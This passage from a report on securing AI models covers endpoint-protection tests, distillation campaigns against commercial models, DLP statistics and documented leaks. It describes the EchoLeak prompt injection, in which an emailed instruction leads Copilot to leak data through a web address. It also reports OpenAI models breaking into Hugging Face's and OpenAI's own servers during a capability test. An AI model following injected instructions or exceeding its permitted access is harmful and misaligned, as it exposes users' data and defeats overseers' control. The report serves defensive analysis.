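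Redaction also requires more precision than a warning does. Finding half of an address is enough to justify a warning, but if the tool deletes only that half, the rest goes to the model. In Vats and colleagues' test, Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.171 when a match had to begin and end in exactly the right place. Removing too much is also a problem, so *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), which compares redaction designs on synthetic text, measures how many useful business terms survive as well as how many personal details the tool finds.

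### How early endpoint products stop an attack

AV-Comparatives (2025), a testing laboratory, ran 50 attack scenarios against each of 12 endpoint products. An attack could have three phases: taking over a first machine, spreading through the network, and reaching the data. If a product did not stop the attack in one phase, the testers continued to the next.

All 12 products eventually stopped all 50 attacks. In the first phase, the products stopped between 74 and 100 per cent of them. Ten products had stopped every attack by the end of the second phase, and the other two each let three attacks reach the third phase. AV-Comparatives did not certify those two, and their vendors chose to remain anonymous.

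One of the anonymous products scored 89.3 per cent for automatic blocking. This score is the average of the shares of attacks stopped by the end of each phase, which were 74, 94 and 100 per cent. It does not mean that about a tenth of the attacks succeeded, since the product had stopped them all by the end of the third phase. The timing still matters to the owner of a model, because an intruder in the third phase has reached the valuable files and may already be copying them.

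The vendors' engineers helped configure the products, and some chose very aggressive settings. Customers with milder settings might stop fewer attacks, and customers who copied the aggressive settings might get more false alarms from their own unusual software. Seven of the 12 products did not wrongly block or report anything in the laboratory's trials of normal activity. In the 2026 edition, 11 of 14 products passed, according to the press announcement *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

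A product can also record an attack without alerting anyone. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) distinguishes immediate alerts from stored records that an analyst has to search. Stored records alone wouldn't interrupt a thief copying the insurer's model.

The best-known public test is MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, which the US Department of Defense backs. In the round published in December 2025, MITRE (2025) imitated a criminal group known for tricking staff and exploiting cloud accounts, and a Chinese state espionage group. It was the first round to include attacks within cloud infrastructure. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the products, so vendors can choose how to summarise them. Sophos, for example, advertises 100 per cent detection across 90 steps, but a footnote says the figure came from the "Configuration Change" run. Judging by the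 name, the company had adjusted its settings, so the figure is poor evidence of what the product would detect the first time it encountered an attack.

Fewer vendors now take part in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that the team may have made the 2025 test too hard. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* suggests that some vendors preferred to spend the effort on their own products. Buyers therefore can't use the 2025 round to compare several of the largest suppliers. A new British testing programme, PIVOT, includes CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, and its organiser, SE Labs, expects to publish results in January 2027.

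### Insiders, unmanaged devices and GPU servers

The attacks in these tests come from outsiders, who have to break in, explore the network and usually gain further rights. The product has a chance to detect them at each step. A member of the insurer's data team who copies the fraud model with their own account can skip all these steps. MITRE's cloud scenario is closer to this case because its attackers misuse valid identities, but they still have to explore a network they don't know.

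The tests also assume that the product is installed. AV-Comparatives bases its cost estimates on a company with 5,000 PCs and an agent for each, so the estimates don't cover a handler's personal phone. The tests largely leave out GPU servers too. *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), from the standards body AMTSO, lists Windows as the only platform, whereas servers that run large models normally use Linux.

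Exercises against whole organisations include more of these complications, though they don't measure any single product. Teams from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gained high-level control of two critical infrastructure organisations' networks (The Hacker News, 2026, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*). Only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, two OpenAI models working on their own compromised a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a route for them to find (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

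For model theft, an organisation would learn more from a trial on its own systems. The insurer could copy a checkpoint of its fraud model from a workstation to a memory stick, then from the GPU server to an outside cloud account, and check which transfers its tools logged or stopped. It should repeat the trial with an ordinary backup of similar size, because it would soon switch off a tool that blocked both. To test whether a tool detects extraction, a provider would need to mix known extraction queries into normal traffic at its API gateway. Researchers have tested specialised detectors this way, but a DLP tool would need the same trial before a provider could rely on it.

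## What monitoring of live services shows

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that outsiders were collecting their models' answers to train other models (distillation). These reports are good evidence that large-scale distillation happens outside the laboratory, but no one else can check who was responsible without the providers' records. Evidence on what employees type into chatbots comes mostly from companies that sell data loss prevention (DLP) tools, and their percentages depend heavily on what each company counts. OWASP used thousands of recorded incidents to rank the risks in its 2026 list, but it gave a community vote three times as much weight.

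### Campaigns against Gemini, GPT and Claude

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The prompts included instructions to keep the "thinking content" in the user's language, and covered so many subjects that Google suspected an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and, according to the company, protected the reasoning. Google attributes such attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world, not to state hacking groups.

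On the same day, 12 February, OpenAI sent a US House of Representatives committee a memo about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's report on the memo. OpenAI had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees who reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI said that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop it.

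Anthropic published more detailed figures later that month. In a June letter that Reuters saw, it accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign.

| Report | Alleged imitator | Accounts | Volume | Reported aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |
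| OpenAI's memo, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Not given | Training the next version of its R1 model |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | About 24,000 for all three companies | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Included above | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images |
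| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Included above | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Anthropic's letter, June | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Faster progress towards the abilities of Mythos Preview, an advanced Claude model |

The smallest campaign that Anthropic described, DeepSeek's, involved about 15 times as many answers as Zhang and colleagues bought for their distillation experiment. But the number of answers is a poor measure of what an imitator gained, since many of them may have been repetitive or useless for training.

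The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. Somebody who uses a coding assistant at work could easily send more, so a daily limit could hardly have distinguished the campaign's accounts from ordinary users. Some of the campaign's accounts may have been much busier than the average, though.

Anthropic announced new detection tools in February, along with stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. The campaign that began two months later was still larger than the three earlier ones combined. This suggests the measures did not deter a determined imitator, although the figures don't show how much traffic the measures blocked.

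### How the providers recognised the traffic

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. An honest customer might well send it, but Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times.

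Some prompts were suspicious in themselves. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that such reasoning can be useful for training even if it is invented.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This switch would be weak evidence alone, because many honest customers also move quickly to a new model. Anthropic combined this evidence with technical information about the requests and with MiniMax's published product plans.

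All of this evidence came from the provider's API, its account records and its partners. Endpoint protection or a DLP agent on Anthropic's own laptops would not have recorded any of it. This kind of monitoring would matter less for the fraud model, which only the insurer's staff can query, but it would matter a great deal if the insurer sold access to other insurers.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) warned that many measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate use. Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

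### The advisory by three US agencies

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six of them and, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, lists the models each one targeted:

- DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024.
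- Moonshot AI has collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT for its Kimi models since mid-2025.
- Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax extracted written reasoning and material for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and attempted prompt injection against the coding tool Claude Code.
- StepFun extracted reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026.
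- Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

These token counts are hard to compare with Anthropic's exchange counts because exchanges vary in length. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, three billion tokens would be three million exchanges, fewer than Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. If the exchanges came from long coding sessions, the number would be much lower.

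The agencies describe imitators who used one account from many internet addresses, or sent requests through cloud companies and resellers that removed identifying information. When a provider blocked one route, the imitator's software switched to another automatically. A provider that closes accounts one at a time may therefore interrupt a campaign only briefly.

According to the advisory, DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models. They are more careful about the Chinese state's part, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

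One recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators without telling them, but inform legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that any ordinary customer wrongly flagged would get worse answers and have no way to know. Several defences that alter answers also did little in laboratory tests against imitators who filtered their data or asked again.

### Why outsiders cannot check who was responsible

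Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

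Publishing the records could expose innocent customers and show imitators what to hide. Without the records, outsiders cannot rule out errors, such as blaming a company for a researcher who acted alone or for a reseller with several clients. Testing the finished model would not settle the question, because laboratory tests for copying missed many models that had been trained on another model's outputs and sometimes flagged models that had copied nothing.

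The way people in China get access to American models adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially there, and a grey market supplies it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes suppliers who register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. Some recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks. Proxies known as transfer stations then forward customers' requests. Customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, who may pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. The stations cover part of the discount by selling logs of requests and answers to Chinese model developers.

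Suppose a student in Shanghai asks Claude for help with a program through a transfer station, which then sells the exchange to a competing developer. The developer gets a training example without opening an account. The request is a real student's question and looks like one to Anthropic, so a provider's figures can miss some of the answers that end up in a competitor's training data.

The counts of exchanges can also include unrelated requests. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but it did not explain how it separated the two when it counted exchanges. Logs sold as Claude's answers may also contain another model's, because some stations, according to Uren, charge for a leading model and secretly send the request to a cheaper one.

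Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the accusations. It competes with the companies it names, and it has long supported US export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the accusation against Alibaba gave new momentum to proposals to update export controls, which Anthropic had asked for. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, but it is not evidence that the accusation is false.

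There is some confirmation of the accusation against DeepSeek. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI and Anthropic then separately accused DeepSeek, and the three agencies repeated the accusation. Because these accounts agree, it is unlikely that the accusation was simply invented. But the sources may not be independent. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, and an outsider can't tell how much the agencies relied on their own intelligence and how much on the providers' findings.

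### Replies from China, and how much distillation matters

None of the three companies that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, and none of the six in the advisory answered requests for comment.

China's commerce ministry replied that the advisory was groundless and had no legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of trying to suppress competition. *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (CNA, 2026) reports that the ministry had gone further in July, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

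This defence is partly sound, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Toner describes the campaigns against American companies as breaches of the companies' terms of service, which is a matter of contract. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, cites a US official's account of a July meeting at which US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to that official, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against such theft, but made no firm commitment.

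The ministry's denial is harder to accept in its broadest form. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* introduces a translation in which the ministry, responding to US accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models at all. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found researchers openly describing the practice. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

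Anyone can read these papers, so they are better evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers than a provider's statement is. They are not evidence of fraudulent accounts or of the volumes in Anthropic's reports. Academics in many countries publish similar work. Toner says people largely regard it as legitimate as long as the result doesn't compete commercially with the original. The Reuters documents show that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

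People who accept that the campaigns took place still disagree about how much they helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner likewise considers distillation unlikely to be the only or even the primary cause, though its role is unclear from public information. Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some phases of training.

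Developers' experience also suggests a smaller role for distillation. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert notes that developers of fully open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often works better. Lambert thinks distillation now matters less in the later phases of training because reinforcement learning contributes more to final performance. But an imitator can also use a strong model in reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which supplies the reward for such training, and that other campaigns may have collected tasks for a student model to practise on.

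Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation is the core of a successful strategy. Training the same model with and without answers from American models, then comparing the results, would test the claim directly. Only the developers could run this test, and they have little reason to publish the results.

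### What employees put into chatbots

Companies that sell DLP tools also monitor live use, but they look for confidential text on its way to a chatbot. They collect their figures from browser extensions, laptop agents and network gateways at their customers' organisations. These customers may be unusually worried about leaks, or may have bought the tool after one. Vendors also benefit if the problem looks large. Their figures can still be accurate, but readers need to know how many organisations they cover and what the vendor counts as sensitive. A definition that includes every customer's name will produce a much higher figure than one limited to medical records and passwords.

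Detection errors can distort the figure even when the definition is clear. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the detector raised 24,400 alerts, but only 5,000 prompts were sensitive. A vendor that counted every alert as a sensitive prompt would report a rate of 2.4 per cent, almost five times the true rate of 0.5 per cent.

Whether a rate is measured per prompt or per employee matters just as much. Suppose each employee sends 200 prompts a year, and each prompt has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of containing something sensitive. About 63 per cent of employees would send at least one sensitive prompt during the year. Both figures would describe the same behaviour, so a vendor can report the more alarming one.

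Figures on personal accounts and unmanaged devices need to be treated separately. A browser extension may be able to detect whether a claims handler has signed in to a chatbot with a work or personal account, but it can't record anything on the handler's own phone. If the insurer blocks personal accounts on its laptops and measured use falls to zero, the handlers may have switched to the approved assistant or to their phones. A survey can cover phone use, but some people won't admit to breaking a rule and others won't know they broke one.

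Academic researchers can instead study public collections of real chatbot conversations. Unlike with vendors' data, other researchers can read the same conversations and apply a different definition. But people who know that others may read their conversations will probably leave out an employer's secrets. Researchers can also seldom tell whether somebody was at work, whose device they used or whether their employer had approved the chatbot. These collections are more useful for studying the kinds of personal detail people reveal, and for testing detectors, than for estimating how often employees leak confidential data.

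The insurer would learn more from its own traffic. It could log prompts for a month without blocking any, then have two trained reviewers label a random sample, including prompts the tool had not flagged. The sample would have to be large, because if one prompt in 200 is sensitive, 1,000 prompts would contain only about five sensitive ones and 10,000 would contain about 50. The reviewers would be reading medical details, so the insurer would need strict access rules and a date for deleting the sample.

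### OWASP's record of incidents

For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents and classified 6,639 of them, or 86 per cent. The incident data counted for 25 per cent of the ranking and the community vote for 75 per cent. This is a firmer basis than votes alone, since members may worry most about whatever has been in the news, but the vote can still outweigh the incident data.

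For example, using invented scores out of ten, a risk that scores 8 in the vote and 2 for incidents gets a combined score of 6.5, while one that scores 5 in the vote and 10 for incidents gets 6.25. The first ranks higher although it rarely appears in the incident records. On the actual list, sensitive information disclosure is second and, in SC Media's account, excessive agency (giving a model more permissions or independence than it needs) is third. Neither position measures how often such incidents happen. Readers have to compare the two scores before OWASP combines them to see where the members' vote and the incident data differed.

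The ranking is even less informative about model extraction and weight theft, because the list has no category for either. An incident in which somebody copied a model would have to go in another category or remain unclassified. The 1,075 unclassified incidents make up 14 per cent of the total, so a rare category could be considerably more common than it appears if many of them belonged to it.

Quiet thefts are also less likely to enter such a collection. A user who sees a chatbot reveal its system prompt can post a screenshot within minutes. But when an administrator copies the insurer's fraud model, the original file stays in place and the service keeps running. The insurer has to notice the copy, work out what happened and decide to make it public. If it noticed 30 of every 100 thefts and disclosed a fifth of those, six would become public.

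Extraction has a similar problem, since usually only the provider can observe the pattern across accounts. Providers also choose which cases to publish, so a count based on their reports would partly reflect those choices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes distillation among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

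Counting incidents also ignores their size. A database could give one entry each to the campaign of 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba and to a chatbot answer that revealed one customer's address. Google observed no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking and influence groups it tracks. This is useful evidence about those groups, but it doesn't rule out an insider who copied a file with valid credentials or an undetected intruder.

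## Documented thefts and leaks

Court records, company notices and researchers' reports describe some losses in enough detail to show how they happened. The eight cases below date from 2022 to 2026. In the three thefts, people used access granted to them or to a member of their group, so endpoint protection had no malware to find. A data loss prevention (DLP) tool on a company laptop could realistically have recognised the data in only two cases, when an engineer at Google slowly copied documents and when Samsung employees pasted source code into ChatGPT.

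### LLaMA's weights

When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to each other as they download it, so Meta had no single server to shut down. The largest of the four models had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

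The leak happened during delivery, when Meta was supplying the finished model to users. Meta's controls were the application process and the licence. Whoever posted the files had probably received them with Meta's permission, or from someone who had. Meta's security tools could not have distinguished this person's download from any other approved one, and the forbidden copying happened on a computer Meta did not manage. A university's DLP tool might have detected 130 gigabytes leaving, but universities often exchange data sets of that size and had no reason to register Meta's files as their own secrets.

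Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers query the model there, but this would have limited their study of its internals. The leak probably did Meta only modest commercial harm, since the company published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, five months later. A developer that wanted to keep its model secret could not have reversed such a leak.

### An engineer's copies at Google

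Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the job gave Ding authorised access to confidential material about that hardware and software. The stolen documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models. The department's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, also lists a custom network card. The documents did not include model weights. Such knowledge of how to build AI systems belongs mainly to the development stage.

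According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on a company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The first indictment cited more than 500 files. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, which announced the expanded charges of February 2025, puts the number at more than 1,000, an average of about 20 a week.

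Text pasted into a note gets a new file name and hash, and usually loses any confidentiality label. The words stay the same, so document fingerprinting could still have matched long passages if Google had indexed the originals and the tool could read text inside PDFs. Endpoint protection would have recorded an employee using a note-taking program and then a browser. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the network, would not have helped either, because even at one megabyte each, a thousand PDFs come to only one gigabyte over nearly a year.

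Google had a DLP system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. It also identified each device before letting it onto the network, required two-factor authentication, and compared employees' login locations with the doors they opened with their badges. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the Justice Department as saying that Ding allegedly evaded the DLP systems. The indictment alleges only that he evaded "immediate detection". The difference matters because Google's records of network activity later revealed the uploads, and a system can log a transfer without alerting anyone to it.

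On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected it. Six days later, Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that all copies had been destroyed. Google still did not know about the earlier uploads. Around 29 December, it learned that Ding had presented at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then locked Ding's laptop, searched Ding's network history and found uploads going back more than 19 months. The same search after the first alert could have found them three weeks sooner. The FBI carried out a search warrant on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding's one-way flight to Beijing.

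Google's door records also made it appear that Ding was at the office while he was in China. Camera footage showed that another employee had scanned his badge.

At trial, the defence argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports the defence's claims that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. The indictment, by contrast, describes access to the trade secrets as limited to employees whose work required it. The jury convicted Ding, but protection that satisfies a court may still be too loose for a DLP tool to work well. A rule that acts on labels will miss inconsistently labelled files, and when many people can open a document, one more person opening it is not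 unusual.

In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" an intent to make money off that government, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand. In an earlier order, the same judge had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit personally and to help the start-up, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

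*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The defence maintained that Ding never used, transferred or sold the documents, but even if that is true, Google lost control of them at the first upload.

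### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and limited access to selected organisations that would use it to test and secure their own systems. Later that month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had viewed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration also supported the account.

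One member of the forum reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and worked out where to find the model with the help of details from a data breach at another supplier, the AI recruiting and training start-up Mercor. Anthropic was by then also delivering the model to its first customers, but the group gained access through the evaluator's account.

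Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. CBS News reported that the company had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Two days after Bloomberg's report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group was reportedly still using the model.

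None of these reports describes a copy of the weights, though "leaked" in that title could suggest that the model's files were taken. The group could send requests to Mythos as long as the login worked, and Anthropic could in principle end this by revoking it. The case still counts as model theft under the Alliance's definition, but no entry on OWASP's current list fits it well.

If the group's members connected from their own computers, endpoint protection on Anthropic's or the contractor's laptops would not have recorded their activity. A DLP tool would have found no confidential document in the requests. The login was valid, but a device check at every request might have stopped them because their computers would not have been registered. Usage monitoring would have needed to examine more than the subject of the requests, because the group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so as not to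 attract attention.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the approved companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. This is a good argument for limiting the number of accounts. Lindner also concluded that if an online forum could get access, China must already have it. That is possible, but the forum's access depended on a member who was a contractor, so it is not evidence that anyone else got in.

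### Source code and meeting notes at Samsung

South Korean newspapers reported three disclosures at Samsung's semiconductor business in spring 2023, within about three weeks of the company allowing its staff to use ChatGPT. Two employees pasted in source code to have it corrected or improved, and a third pasted in the text of a recorded meeting to get minutes. No attack was involved, and the employees were using ChatGPT to do their jobs. The model was in its delivery stage, and the loss occurred on the customer's side.

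Employees were visiting a website their employer allowed, so there was nothing for endpoint protection to block. Data loss prevention tools would have been more likely to catch the code than the meeting transcript, because Samsung could have fingerprinted its code repositories in advance and checked text sent to the chatbot for matches. The transcript was new and could not have been fingerprinted in advance, so a tool would have had to recognise from the meaning alone that the discussion was confidential.

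Samsung responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, which is about 25 lines of code at 40 characters a line. This would stop somebody from pasting a whole file without thinking, but an employee who wanted help with a 200-line program could send it in eight pieces. Samsung later banned generative AI tools, but only on company devices.

After the text reached OpenAI, its confidentiality depended on how OpenAI handled it. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out. The known loss is that an outside company received Samsung's code. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that ChatGPT repeated the code to another user.

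### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories in readable text, secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it.

This failure also occurred during delivery, but on the provider's side. An endpoint agent on the database server would have recorded the database program answering queries, which is its normal work. A customer's DLP tool could have kept a medical report out of the chat, but it could not inspect the logs that DeepSeek kept afterwards. A DLP tool that scanned DeepSeek's stored data could have flagged the private conversations and keys in the logs. More simply, DeepSeek could have regularly scanned its own internet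 addresses for services that did not require a password.

Wiz established that the data was exposed but did not establish that a criminal had taken it. Other people may have found the database before Wiz did, and determining whether anyone had would require complete access logs. The exposure alone counts as sensitive data disclosure under the Alliance's definition.

### Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

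Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a user's emails, documents and chats, which it retrieves from Microsoft's servers. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described a weakness in Copilot called EchoLeak, a prompt injection that required no click from the victim. An attacker would send an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the model. If the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retrieval system could add the email to the model's input. The model might then follow the instructions and put private information from the same input into a web address in its answer. The user's software would fetch that address automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

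Microsoft had defences against each step, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links. The researchers found a way past each defence and combined these bypasses. Microsoft corrected the fault on its own servers and said that it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such a leak was possible in a widely used product, but it is not a known theft.

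A laptop's endpoint agent would have recorded Copilot or a browser loading part of a page, with no malicious program involved. A DLP gateway that decrypted web traffic could have inspected the web address, but the researchers' route went through a Microsoft service that organisations normally trust, and the private data would have been a short fragment of a long address. The software could have stopped such a leak more effectively at retrieval, by keeping a stranger's email apart from confidential files, and when displaying the answer, by not loading outside content.

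The second fault concerned DLP rules, which organisations can use to stop Copilot from processing emails they have labelled confidential. Early in 2026, Copilot reportedly summarised labelled emails in users' sent and draft folders despite such rules. Microsoft attributed this to a code error and began rolling out a fix.

According to Microsoft, the fault gave users only information they were already authorised to see. If so, the harm was smaller than in most of the other cases, because a user who received a summary of their own sent email learned nothing new. But the organisations had decided that the assistant should not process this material at all, and for a time that restriction did not work in two folders.

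Unlike the other cases, this one involved a DLP rule written for the route on which it failed. The label and the rule were correct, but Microsoft's software did not apply them in every folder. An agent on the user's laptop could not have enforced the rule, because Copilot retrieved the emails on Microsoft's servers. A customer could have found the fault by putting a harmless email labelled confidential in each folder, asking Copilot to summarise it, and repeating this short test after every major update.

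### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets for other organisations, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company did not at first name the source of the attack and was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data sets.

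OpenAI then said that the intruders were its own models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that they broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. A follow-up in August showed that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

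This disclosure happened during the evaluation stage, and the organisation that suffered the break-in was not the one running the evaluation. This is also the case best suited to endpoint protection. An agent installed on the 41 servers could have recorded unfamiliar programs and connections, much as it would with a human intruder. DLP was less suited, because a program that reads a password on a server and uses it there need not send it through any channel that a DLP tool inspects. OpenAI had the earliest opportunity to prevent the break-in, by blocking the test environment's route to other companies' systems.

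Hugging Face also had to avoid a second disclosure during its investigation. The attack records contained credentials, so sending them to a model hosted by another company would have disclosed those credentials too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it ran the analysis on its own infrastructure using GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, so the credentials stayed inside the company. The insurer would face the same choice if it wanted a chatbot to help analyze logs from a breach of its claims archive.

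### The cases side by side

The last two columns of the table give a judgement of what each tool could have detected if the affected organisation had installed and configured it well. They record what the tools actually did only where stated.

| Case | What was lost or exposed | Route and stage | Main controls in place | Endpoint protection | DLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
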